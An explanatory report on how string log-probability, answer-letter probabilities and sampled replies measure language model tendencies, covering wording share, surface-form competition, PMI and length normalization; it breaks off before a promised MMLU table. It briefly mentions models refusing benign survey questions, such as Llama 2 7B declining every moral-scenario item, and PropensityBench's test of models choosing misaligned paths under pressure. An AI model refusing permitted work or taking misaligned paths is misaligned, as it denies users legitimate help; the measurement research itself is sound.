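# String log-probability and semantic behavior as measures of what a language model tends to do

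## What does a string's log-probability measure, and why use it to study behavior?

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and it generates a reply by drawing one piece at a time from those probabilities. Researchers often want to know how strongly a model tends towards some behavior, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong, refusing a harmful request or reproducing a page of a copyrighted novel. They can let the model write many replies and count the ones that show the behavior. Or they can pick one exact text that would show it, the target string, and compute the probability that the model gives to that text. They usually report the natural logarithm of this probability, called the string log-probability. It takes far less computation than generating and counting replies, but it measures something narrower, because a model can show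 almost any behavior in many different words.

### From tokens to strings

Models handle text as tokens: whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give the size of this list as 32,000 for Llama 1, an early model family from Meta. At each step the model computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. With z(v) for the logit of token v:

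p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note, and we want the probability that the model replies only "Sure!". If the model gives 0.5 to "Sure", 0.2 to the exclamation mark, and 0.1 to a special end marker after that, the string has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. Its log-probability is the natural logarithm of 0.01, about −4.61, which is also the sum of the logarithms of the three token probabilities.

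Researchers use the logarithm mostly for practical reasons. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* notes that the total probability of a large sample of text can get extremely small. Even fifty tokens with a probability of one half each have a total probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, while the natural logarithm is a manageable −34.7.

Including the end marker in the example changes what the probability measures. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, distinguish the probability of a complete string from its prefix probability, which is the chance that a reply begins with that string, whatever follows. "Sure!" has a prefix probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, but its probability as a complete reply is only 0.01, because the end marker follows it with probability 0.1.

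### What counts as a tendency

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call a model's systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviors "propensities", and they object that the usual summary scores depend on the mix of situations in the test. The objection seems right, so this report defines a disposition as how likely a model is to show a behavior, given a stated set of prompts and stated sampling settings. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models choose a misaligned path when one is available, likewise reports each score for a specific context, such as maximum pressure on the model with tool names that signal harm. It also reports a separate baseline score for no pressure.

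The sampling settings matter as much as the prompts. The main one is temperature, a number T by which the software divides all logits before the softmax. If the model is choosing between two tokens with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 0.88 and 0.12. At T = 0.5 the logits become 4 and 0, and the second token's probability drops to 0.02. At T = 0 the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so its output is deterministic. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses temperature 0, so the only randomness in its probabilities comes from the choice of prompt.

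Other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k tokens with the highest logits, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.8, the token at 0.12 can never appear.

Published measurements use different sampling settings. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, draw 20 replies per scenario at temperature 1.0 to sample from the model's unscaled distribution. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) draws 100 replies per behavior at temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.8. A behavior that appears occasionally under the first settings could be absent under the second, even in the same model. A log-probability taken directly from the softmax corresponds to sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. Comparing it with a sampled rate requires either sampling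 the same way or computing the string's probability under the truncated distribution, as Cooper and colleagues do for top-k with k = 40.

### One wording within a behavior

Fix one prompt and one set of sampling settings. Let S be the set of all complete responses that show the behavior. The behavior probability P(S) is the sum of p(s) over every response s in S. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark for methods that search out rare behaviors, define it in this way, and they also define the conditional probability of a single response given that the behavior occurs. For a response s in S this is

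p(s|S) = p(s) / P(S).

This quantity is the wording share, the fraction of the behavior that falls on the target string. Multiplying both sides by P(S) and taking logarithms gives the identity on which everything later depends:

log p(s) = log P(S) + log p(s|S).

The string log-probability is therefore the sum of the log-probability of the behavior and the log-probability of the phrasing given that behavior. If the model in the example agrees to write the doctor's note in 40% of its replies, counting every wording, then "Sure!" accounts for 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.025 of the replies that agree. Most of the −4.61 comes from phrasing, which contributes −3.69, while the behavior contributes −0.92.

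The wording share cannot exceed 1, so the string probability p(s) is only a lower bound on the behavior probability P(S). If a complete response that shows the behavior has a probability of 0.3, the behavior occurs at least 30% of the time on that prompt. If the response has a probability of one in a billion, the behavior may be just as rare, or it may occur in nearly every reply with different wording.

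In work on memorized text, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and computed a probability of 0.1431 that it would continue with the book's exact words. Two other continuations, each slightly different from the original, had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671. Someone worried about copyright would presumably count all three, for a total of at least 0.3579. The exact wording therefore accounts for at most 40% of the behavior's probability, and it was not the most likely of the three. This is a mild case because the variants have to stay within a few edits of a fixed text, whereas responses that agree with a user can have almost no wording in common.

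The same identity applies when we compare two models or two stages of training. If log p(s) drops from one to the other, the drop can come from either term, and we can't tell which from the sum alone.

The identity holds for each prompt separately, but not for averages over several prompts, because an average of logarithms is not the logarithm of an average. If P(S) is 0.5 on one prompt and one in a million on another, the model shows the behavior a quarter of the time overall. Averaging the two log-probabilities and exponentiating the result gives about 0.0007. Averaging log-probabilities over a test set, which is common practice, therefore gives a great deal of weight to prompts on which the behavior hardly ever happens.

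### Openings and answer letters give no such bound

The lower bound applies only to a complete response that belongs to S. Many studies score just the opening of a response, and the probability of an opening includes all its continuations, even those that reverse it. In the example, "Sure" has a probability of 0.5 as the first token, but the model agrees to write the note in only 40% of replies. Some replies that begin with "Sure" continue "Sure you want to do that?", or agree in the first sentence and decline in the second. P(S) is at least the probability of the opening multiplied by the probability that a reply with this opening goes on to show the behavior, and scoring only the opening leaves out this second factor.

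The probability of an answer letter has the same defect. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reads the probabilities of letters such as A and B at the first generated token, and notes that they do not measure the probability of a chain-of-thought model's final answer. Such a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it can begin with "A" and still conclude with B.

When a model reasons before answering, even a complete final answer is only part of its response. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models know back to their training data, handles this by placing the model's own generated reasoning between the question and the answer before scoring the answer. The score is conditional on that particular chain of reasoning. The answer's overall probability would be a sum over every chain the model might have written.

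### Four readouts

"Log-probability" in published work can refer to at least four different quantities, and only one of them obeys the bound.

| Readout | Computation | Value in the example | Lower bound on P(S)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full string | Sum of the log-probabilities of all tokens | −4.61, a probability of 0.01 | Yes, for a complete response that shows the behavior |
| Per-token average | The same sum divided by the number of tokens | −1.54, a geometric mean of 0.215 | No |
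| Answer token | Probability of a label such as A, or the gap between the logits of A and B | Needs a prompt that lists the options | No |
| Log ratio | Log-probability of one string minus that of another | −1.61, if the reply "No." has probability 0.05 | No |

Every extra token lowers the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. The per-token average is meant to correct this, but it can overcorrect. In the example, suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.2 and the end marker after it also has a probability of 0.2, so the full reply has a probability of 0.04. "Yes" is then four times as likely as "Sure!", but its per-token average is lower (−1.61 against −1.54). *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found this distortion in a test of verb agreement. After early training, the average for a two-token singular verb was always higher than the score of the one-token plural,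 regardless of which form the sentence required. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compare several corrections and note that only the uncorrected scores are the model's true probabilities.

For answer tokens, researchers often report the logit margin, which is the logit of one label minus the logit of another. At temperature 1, the margin equals log p(A) − log p(B), because both labels have the same softmax denominator and it cancels. The margin doesn't measure how much probability the two labels have in total, so a model can have a large margin even if it would nearly always write something other than either label.

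The log ratio of two strings has the best theoretical support of the four, if the strings match closely. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a sentence as a mixture of how likely its message is and how correctly the sentence expresses it. A model may well prefer the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" to "Cordelia went to the store herself" because sentences about Cordelia are rare. If both strings carry the same message, the message's probability cancels in the ratio, leaving the difference in grammaticality. On matched pairs, the models they tested picked the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. Without the pairing, even the best formula for scoring sentences reached only 0.75 at separating grammatical from ungrammatical ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

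For two behaviors S and T with target strings s and t, the identity gives

log p(s) − log p(t) = [log P(S) − log P(T)] + [log p(s|S) − log p(t|T)],

and the second bracket vanishes only if both strings have the same share of their own behavior. Even then the result concerns two options and no others. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), which scores a model's current answer against its previous one, describes its own measure as a relative preference between two fixed candidates, and not a calibrated probability over all possible answers.

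The choice of readout can change even the direction of a measured effect. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, favored a correct answer over a made-up one. They used the same 2,000 items before and after compressing the model's weights to 4 bits each (quantization). Compression raised accuracy by 9.8 percentage points when they scored answers by per-token average, but by only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, when they used the full-string sum. When they scored by answer letter, accuracy fell by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 after averaging over two orders of the options. The disagreement may well be smaller elsewhere, since these are tiny models that often score near chance, and Qian and colleagues find that the letter format becomes more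 competitive as models grow. The study has no independent standard for deciding which figure is right.

### The practical case for log-probability

One drawback of sampling replies and counting those that show a behavior is that counting needs a judge, which can be a rule, a trained classifier or another language model. Abbas and colleagues checked several judges against human labels. A common type of keyword detector found 33.3% of refusals in a sample that deliberately included two kinds of reply it was known to miss, and 60% of refusals outside those two groups. WildGuard, a classifier with seven billion parameters, found 95.2%. The two human annotators did not agree especially well with each other before they reconciled their labels.

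Judges can also be accurate. When Taubenfeld and colleagues asked a language model to match replies to one of two opposite actions, its answers agreed with their own labels in all 100 cases they checked. But using a judge takes work. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) have a language model first classify whether a reply is informative about a trait, then score the trait from 0 to 100. They calibrated the judge prompts beforehand on separate cases. With a fixed string, someone only has to decide once that the string shows the behavior, and its probability can then be calculated without a judge.

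Researchers also use log-probability because it takes less computation than sampling. To score a string, they feed it to the model and read off the probability of each token. This procedure, called teacher forcing, takes a single pass through the model and gives an exact figure. According to Cooper and colleagues, sampling M replies takes roughly M times as much computation, and a behavior with a probability of 0.01 requires about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Teacher forcing also works on text that the model did not produce. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge that models hold but do not express, uses it to score correct answers that the model never generated.

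However, this saving applies only to one string at a time, because it comes from leaving out the other wordings. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) observes that there is no equivalent shortcut for all the close variants of a text, because there are far too many to score one by one.

Safety researchers probably value log-probabilities most because they are graded. If a behavior has probability p, the chance that M independent samples contain no case of it is (1 − p)^M. For a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 replies, a thousand samples will contain no case about nine times out of ten. Wu and Hilton point out that when a probability is far below 1/M, the sampled rate is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. A log-probability can. It can also show gradual change. Qian and colleagues note that when a model's probability for the correct answer rises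 steadily, its accuracy does not improve until that answer overtakes the others. String scores can therefore give smooth curves across model sizes where counts stay flat.

But the log-probability gives a graded measure of p(s), and the question was about P(S). Suppose a thousand samples from each of two models contain no case of some behavior, and the target string has a log-probability of −20 in one model and −30 in the other. The behavior could be about 22,000 times rarer in the second model, or it could be equally rare in both, with the second model less likely to express it in those words.

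## Why can a likely behavior have an unlikely wording?

Suppose model A shows some behavior in 30% of its replies to a prompt, and those replies are divided evenly among 300 wordings, so each wording has a probability of 0.001. Model B shows the behavior in only 5% of its replies, but 40% of those replies use one stock phrase, which has a probability of 0.02. Suppose the stock phrase is also one of model A's 300 wordings. If a researcher uses it as the target string, its log-probability is −6.91 in model A and −3.91 in model B. The string is 20 times as likely in model B, even though the behavior is six times as likely in model A.

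The error comes entirely from the difference in wording shares. A string's probability is the probability of the behavior multiplied by the wording's share of that behavior. The stock phrase has a share of 1/300 in model A and 0.4 in model B, which is 120 times larger. So although model A is six times as likely as model B to show the behavior, it is only one twentieth as likely to produce the stock phrase. Testing a different one of model A's wordings wouldn't raise its score, because they are all equally likely.

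A reply can also have far more than three hundred wordings. Ten independent choices between two equally likely phrasings give 1,024 wordings, and twenty give about a million. Each choice halves the wording share, which lowers log p(s) by 0.69 without changing P(S). The total reduction probably differs a lot between behaviors. Models often refuse in a stock sentence, whereas the text of a compliant answer depends on the request, so comparing the log-probabilities of one refusal and one compliant answer could make a model look more inclined to refuse than it is.

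### The whirlpool bath

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "surface-form competition" in *Surface Form Competition* to describe how different wordings of the same answer divide probability among themselves. They studied multiple-choice tests, where researchers commonly take the model's answer to be the option whose text is the most probable continuation of the question. One question asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, but the model assigns probability to every possible string, and "Bathtub" and "A bathtub" are much more common ways to give the same answer. This leaves "Whirlpool bath" with little probability, so it can lose to an option that makes no sense.

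Holtzman and colleagues give another example, a question about the most populous nation in North America. OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the test's author writes "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", "Canada" has the higher probability, although the model and the meaning of the option are unchanged.

Their remedy compares each option's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral stub, which they call a domain premise. For CommonsenseQA, the test that contains the bath question, the stub is "? the answer is:". With x for the question and d for the stub, the score of an option s is

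PMI(s) = log p(s|x) − log p(s|d).

They call this domain conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI), and it measures how much the question raises the probability of the option. "Whirlpool bath" is unlikely after the stub too, so the subtraction removes much of the penalty for rarity. They use a stub because GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave wildly varying estimates for answers with no context.

We can see what the subtraction does by splitting each term into behavior probability and wording share, where S is now the set of all strings that express the same answer:

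PMI(s) = [log P(S|x) − log P(S|d)] + [log p(s|S, x) − log p(s|S, d)].

If the question has no effect on how the model words the answer, the second bracket is zero and PMI doesn't depend on the wording, which is the argument for using it. But the first bracket compares the answer's probability under two prompts, so it doesn't give P(S|x). An answer whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 gets a ratio of 100, while one whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6 gets a ratio of 2. PMI therefore ranks an answer the model would give 1% of the time above one it would give 60% of the time. Qian and colleagues point out that a PMI-adjusted "answer probability" can exceed 1.

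The PMI correction may be acceptable for choosing among a few listed options, since the score only has to rank the right one first. As a measure of disposition, it has a serious flaw, because it removes tendencies that don't depend on the prompt. A model that agreed with every user on every topic would be about as likely to agree after the stub as after the question, so its PMI for agreeing would be close to zero.

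### How well the correction worked

Holtzman and colleagues tested PMI on 16 test sets with every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3. With the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, PMI gave the best or equal best accuracy on ten of the 16. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

| Test | Raw probability | Per-token average | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
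| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The gain on OpenBookQA is very large. On HellaSwag, PMI does worse than the raw probability and far worse than the per-token average. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-2 wrote the test's wrong endings, which tend to stay on topic but are strange in themselves. An ending that is improbable regardless of the passage is therefore likely to be wrong, and PMI subtracts that evidence. On ARC-Easy, they suspect that many correct answers are stock phrases, which PMI also penalizes. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and it would have been hard to predict from the theory alone which tests PMI would help and which it would hurt.

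Higher accuracy does not show that surface-form competition caused the original errors. Holtzman and colleagues tested this directly with COPA, in which the model chooses between two causes or two effects. In the usual version, the model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as endings for "The bar closed because". They reversed the question, so that the model scores the ending "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Both options now have the same target string, so its wording cannot favor either one.

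The clearest result comes from a single question. In the usual version, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. In natural logarithms, that difference makes the first answer about 55 times as likely as the second, although they mean nearly the same thing. After the reversal, the ending had a log-probability of about −12 in both versions.

The overall accuracies are less convincing. If competition had been holding down the raw score, removing it should have raised accuracy. Accuracy rose for four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same for one, and fell for three, including the largest, where it dropped from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gap between the reversed version and ordinary PMI to less natural phrasing, which could also explain these drops. But in that case the reversal changed both the competition and the phrasing,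 and their conclusion that competition is the main cause of the lower raw scores seems stronger than this experiment supports.

### How much competition is there?

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, objected that earlier work had judged its corrections only by accuracy, which can rise for many reasons. They proposed a direct measure. For each listed answer ℓ, let S(ℓ) be the set of all strings that mean the same thing, including ℓ itself. The amount of competition is

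C = Σ [P(S(ℓ)) − p(ℓ)], where the sum runs over the listed answers.

Each term is the probability that goes to an answer's synonyms instead of the answer's own wording. In the two-model example, with the stock phrase as the only listed answer, C is 0.299 for model A and 0.03 for model B.

Nobody can list every synonym, so Wiegreffe and colleagues bound C from above. Let M be the total probability of the listed answers. All the synonyms together can have at most what is left over, so C is at most 1 − M. It follows that competition cannot have changed the model's choice if

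1 − M < p(first) − p(second),

where p(first) and p(second) are the probabilities of the two most likely listed answers. Suppose that "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The remaining probability is 0.10, and even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45. The bound requires that no listed answer is the beginning of another, since otherwise the sum M would count some text twice. They found at most 24 violations in 1,140 questions from MMLU, a test of 57 school and professional subjects.

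If a question meets the condition, competition made no difference to the choice. Competition may also have made no difference when a question fails the condition, because much of the leftover probability can belong to wrong answers or to text that doesn't answer the question.

In practice, the probability a model gives to the answer options depends largely on whether the prompt lists them. When the prompt contained only the MMLU question, text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, gave the options 1.2% of the probability on average, and fewer than 1% of questions met the condition. When the prompt also listed the options, they received 91% of the probability, and 92% of questions met the condition. For OPT 30B, an open model from Meta without instruction training, only 6% of questions met the condition when the prompt listed the options. Adding eight worked examples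 raised this to 49%.

This is reassuring for multiple-choice tests, but much less so for research on dispositions. A prompt used to test whether a model flatters its users normally doesn't list possible replies. Without a list, a target string of several words has a probability near zero, nearly all the probability is on other strings, and the condition almost never holds. Adding a list would make it hold more often, but it would also change the prompt, and a disposition is relative to its prompts.

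### More probability on the list, fewer right answers

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that raising M, the total probability a model gives to the answer options, need not raise accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, with one worked example in the prompt, OPT 30B had an M of 1.6% and answered 57.4% of questions correctly. Adding the options to the prompt as text raised M to 75.8% but lowered accuracy to 35.4%. Giving the options letters and having the model pick one raised M to 97.3% and lowered accuracy to 18.4%, just below the 20% expected from guessing. On MMLU, by contrast, switching to lettered options raised text-davinci-003's M from 4.9% to 99.9% and its accuracy from 47.5% to 65.3%.

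I don't think this shows that competition is harmless. Listing the options changes the task as well as the competition, and a model without instruction training may be confused by the unfamiliar format. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of changing the task from the effect of changing the competition.

 It does show that M alone is a poor guide to whether a model's choices are right.

PMI followed a similar pattern. It improved accuracy in nearly every setting where the prompt contained only the question, as Holtzman and colleagues would expect. With one worked example and no listed options, it raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 42.0% to 62.4%. When the prompt listed the options, PMI usually lowered the accuracy of the strongest models. On MMLU, text-davinci-003's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 55.2%. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend PMI without listed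 options for models that have had no instruction training, and lettered options without PMI for instruction-trained models.

### Capitals, spaces and tokens

Some of the probability is spread across forms of the same word rather than across synonyms. "Red" and "red" are different strings, and most tokenizers also distinguish a word with a space before it from the same word without one. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, asked models to complete sentences, such as one about drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and added up the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) instead controls the format of the prompt so that one form of the word is the natural continuation.

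Merging these variants is easy and removes an obvious error, but a larger one remains because the sum leaves out the many other grammatical ways to continue the sentence, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge. In the marble sentences, models without instruction training still gave the two colors together only 30% to 54% of the probability, while the chat versions gave them between 54% and nearly 100%.

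Probability is also spread across the different ways of splitting the same text into tokens. A model might produce "bathtub" as a single token or as "bath" followed by "tub", and the reader would see the same word. The exact probability of the text is the sum over all possible splits, but teacher forcing normally scores only the tokenizer's default. If the default split has a probability of 0.0100 and the other has 0.0002, the reported figure is about 2% too low. The error is probably small in most cases, because models are trained almost entirely on default splits, but the number of possible splits grows quickly with the length of the text.

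Tokenizers matter more when researchers compare languages. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) measured 4.9 characters per token for the Llama 3.2 tokenizer in English, against 3.6 to 3.8 in Spanish, French and Portuguese. The same content therefore takes more tokens in those languages and gets a lower summed log-probability. When they trained a small Spanish model with a tokenizer made for Spanish, its HellaSwag score rose from 52.7% to 56.6%. Part of that gain may come from the model learning more, since the new tokenizer also fits more text into the same number of training tokens.

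### What dividing by length does

*Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of Italian tests, describes the usual remedy for the penalty on long answers, which is to divide an answer's summed log-probability by its length. A widely used evaluation library reports accuracy both with and without this division. It measures length in bytes, which in English nearly equals the number of characters. Other researchers divide by the number of tokens. *LUMOS* and *Inside-Out* exponentiate the average log-probability per token and call the result a normalized probability.

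The name "normalized probability" is misleading because the quantity is a geometric mean, not the probability of any event. Suppose each of model A's 300 wordings has ten tokens. Each wording then has a normalized probability of 0.50, and the 300 add up to 150. The probabilities of separate responses can't total more than 1, so adding these numbers can't recover P(S).

Length normalization doesn't fix the comparison between model A and model B either. Both models score the same stock phrase, so if they share a tokenizer, their log-probabilities are divided by the same number of tokens and their order stays the same. With ten tokens, the normalized probabilities are 0.50 in model A and 0.68 in model B, which makes a twentyfold difference in string probability look like a difference of about a third.

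Dividing log-probability by length matters when the strings differ, as they do in multiple-choice tests. Holtzman and colleagues suggest why it sometimes helps there. Tokenizers tend to produce tokens of roughly similar frequency, so a phrase's length in tokens may be a crude estimate of how rare it is, and dividing by it would then act somewhat like PMI. The correction is approximate at best. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that log-probability on HellaSwag still correlates visibly with answer length after division by bytes. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, found that dividing by characters often beat dividing by tokens on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but some of its models did better with tokens.

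Researchers agree more on conventions for particular tests than on a general rule. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses raw sums for a grammar test, sums divided by the number of characters for five other tests including HellaSwag, and PMI for OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and the harder part of ARC. PMI may not suit larger models. Qian and colleagues compared scoring methods in pairs by how well each separated a model's results from chance. PMI did better in 66% of these comparisons with models of two billion parameters, but in only 17% with models of seven to nine billion. They call the differences between scales suggestive because they had only three larger models.

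### Same training text, different wording

The best recent test of how much phrasing matters comes from Janeiro and colleagues, who trained their own models so they could control the training data. They had another model translate an English corpus into Spanish, then trained an English and a Spanish model on the matching text at sizes of one, three and eight billion parameters. If the translation is good, both models could have learned the same facts, so a large gap between their scores probably comes from the measurement.

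On ARC-Easy, the one-billion-parameter English model led by 5.3 points when answers were scored by raw log-probability sums. Dividing the sums by the number of characters widened the gap to 5.9 points, and dividing by the number of tokens widened it to 8.0. PMI narrowed it only to 4.4. When the models wrote their own answers, their scores were nearly equal, at 33.1% and 33.2%.

That contrast overstates the role of wording. The model wrote its answers after seeing five worked examples in its own language, but the options were scored after an English template with no examples. When the prompts matched, the gap in raw sums fell to about two points, so the prompt accounted for more of the original gap than the phrasing of the answers did. In the Spanish model, an English template lowered the typical log-probability of a correct answer's first token by about 1.0 and hardly affected later tokens.

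To deal with the remaining gap, Janeiro and colleagues had a language model write up to five paraphrases of every answer option and scored each option by its most likely version. The gap on ARC-Easy fell from 2.3 to 0.3 points. On MMLU, where it had been 2.7 to 3.8 points depending on model size, it fell to about half a point. They also trained an English model on text that had been translated into Spanish and back, which changes the wording without changing the language. On HellaSwag, this model scored 4.4 points below the original English model under ordinary scoring and about one point above it with paraphrases. They report that English–Spanish gaps narrowed similarly in open models of 70 and 120 billion parameters.

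A difference of a few points can decide a close comparison between models, but it is far smaller than the error in the example of models A and B. Multiple-choice accuracy hides much of the variation, because a string's probability can change a hundredfold without changing which option ranks first.

In another experiment, Janeiro and colleagues paraphrased only the correct answer and kept the best-scoring version. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for the smallest model and 14 for the larger ones, and they infer that a substantial fraction of errors under ordinary scoring come from mismatched phrasing. But an option with six wordings will tend to beat options with one, whether or not it is correct. Paraphrasing only the wrong answers lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points, as this would predict. When every option had paraphrases, the smallest English model did slightly worse on ARC-Easy than it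 had without them, with 102 answers changing from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. The experiment shows that scores are very sensitive to wording, but it gives little reason to think that ordinary scoring greatly underestimates what models know.

The same problem arises when the model writes its own answer but the answer is graded against a fixed list of strings. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the smallest English model scored 6.1 points higher than the Spanish one when answers had to match a reference exactly. The gap fell to 4.4 points with more reference wordings and better prompts, and to less than 2 points when language models graded the answers.

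### Do paraphrases really mean the same?

All of this work assumes that some set of strings expresses one answer. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) objects that paraphrases are similar in meaning but rarely identical and carry different amounts of information, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to give them similar probabilities. For example, a whirlpool bath is a particular kind of bath, so a higher probability for "bathtub" may reflect a reasonable estimate of what people use, and not just how common the word is.

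The objection is a good reason not to treat every difference between paraphrases as a measurement error. It has less force for behaviors, because a response belongs to S if it shows the behavior, whether or not it means the same as the target string. "Yes, you're right" and "Good point, and the data support you" carry different information, but both count as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Because responses that show the behavior can differ in content as well as phrasing, a single target string will usually have an even smaller share of the behavior's probability than "whirlpool bath" has of the probability of all answers that recommend a bath.

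## Does the probability of an answer letter predict what the model writes or does?

Giving each possible answer a letter avoids the problem of many wordings. If a prompt lists "A: I agree" and "B: I disagree" and asks for a single letter, agreement has only one wording, and its probability is the probability of the token A. This answer-token readout takes one pass through the model and needs no judge. But it measures how the model answers a lettered question, while researchers usually want to know what the model would write to a user or do with tools.

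The most probable answer letter may differ from the answer the model would write out for the same prompt. Even when the two agree, the model may behave differently when it isn't prompted for a letter. Experiments have found both kinds of gap, ranging from almost nothing to a complete reversal.

### Surveys and model-written tests

Researchers borrowed this readout from tests of knowledge. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Look at the Text* that early models such as GPT-3 followed instructions too badly for their written answers to be interpreted reliably, so comparing the probabilities of the options was a sensible substitute.

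Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to behavior in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They had language models write many test questions about tendencies such as flattering the user. Each question had one answer label that matched the tendency and one that didn't, and a model's score depended on how strongly it favored the matching label.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) similarly turned survey questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, into prompts with lettered answers. They treated the next-token probabilities of the letters as the model's distribution of opinion and compared that distribution with the survey respondents'.

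The calculation left out the option "Refused", which can greatly change the result. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "Refused", 0.06 to "favorable" and 0.04 to "unfavorable". If we drop "Refused" and rescale the rest, the model appears to hold a favorable opinion 60% of the time, although it would choose "Refused" 90% of the time.

### Letters and written answers

Chat models write readable answers, so researchers can check the letter against the text. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this with 414 of the Pew questions, choosing ones that ask for views on public issues and not for personal information. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and three models from Mistral. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

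They read the letter by taking the option with the highest first-token probability, this time including "Refused". They read the text by having the model write a reply with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, and training a classifier to identify the option that the reply chose. The classifier agreed with human labels in 99% of test cases, compared with 55% for a simple search for a capital letter followed by a period.

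In Llama 2 7B, the letter and the text did not match 66.2% of the time. Larger versions had lower rates, down to 13.3% for the 70B version. The Mistral models generally had lower rates than the Llama models.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a reply that begins with an answer letter must begin with the highest-ranked one. Apart from classifier errors, the highest-ranked letter and the answer in the text can therefore disagree only if the reply begins with something other than a letter, or if it begins with one letter and ends up choosing another option.

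Refusals account for much of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the time, counting both replies that picked the "Refused" option and replies that declined to answer. The 70B version refused less than 10% of the time, which probably explains much of the improvement with size. The 7B model refused every question in the moral scenarios section of MMLU, although its letter probabilities still produced an answer that could be scored.

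In other cases the model does answer, but not straight away. One reply begins with "Sure!" and names option C about a dozen words later. The model was about to write "Sure" at the first position, so only the remaining probability was available for the letters there. Telling the models to start with a single letter, rather than just to select an option, reduced the mismatch in five of the six.

For some models, the first token is the wrong one to measure because the answer letter usually comes later. Wang and colleagues note in their follow-up study that Llama 2 always starts with a space token, and that Google's Gemma 7B usually starts by repeating "Answer:". They tried reading the second token in Llama 2 and the third in Gemma. This made the readout slightly more robust to changes in the prompt, but still less robust than the written answers.

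The prompt can also change the letter more than it changes the text. When Wang and colleagues added a formatting example that ended in "Answer: C", the readout was C about 85% of the time in Llama 2 70B, compared with 32.1% under the instruction to start with a single letter. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options. In five of the six models, the mismatch between letter and text was higher with the example than with that instruction, even though researchers often add examples to make a model's format more predictable.

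On questions with a correct answer, the choice of readout changes the score. These are their results on MMLU, in percent:

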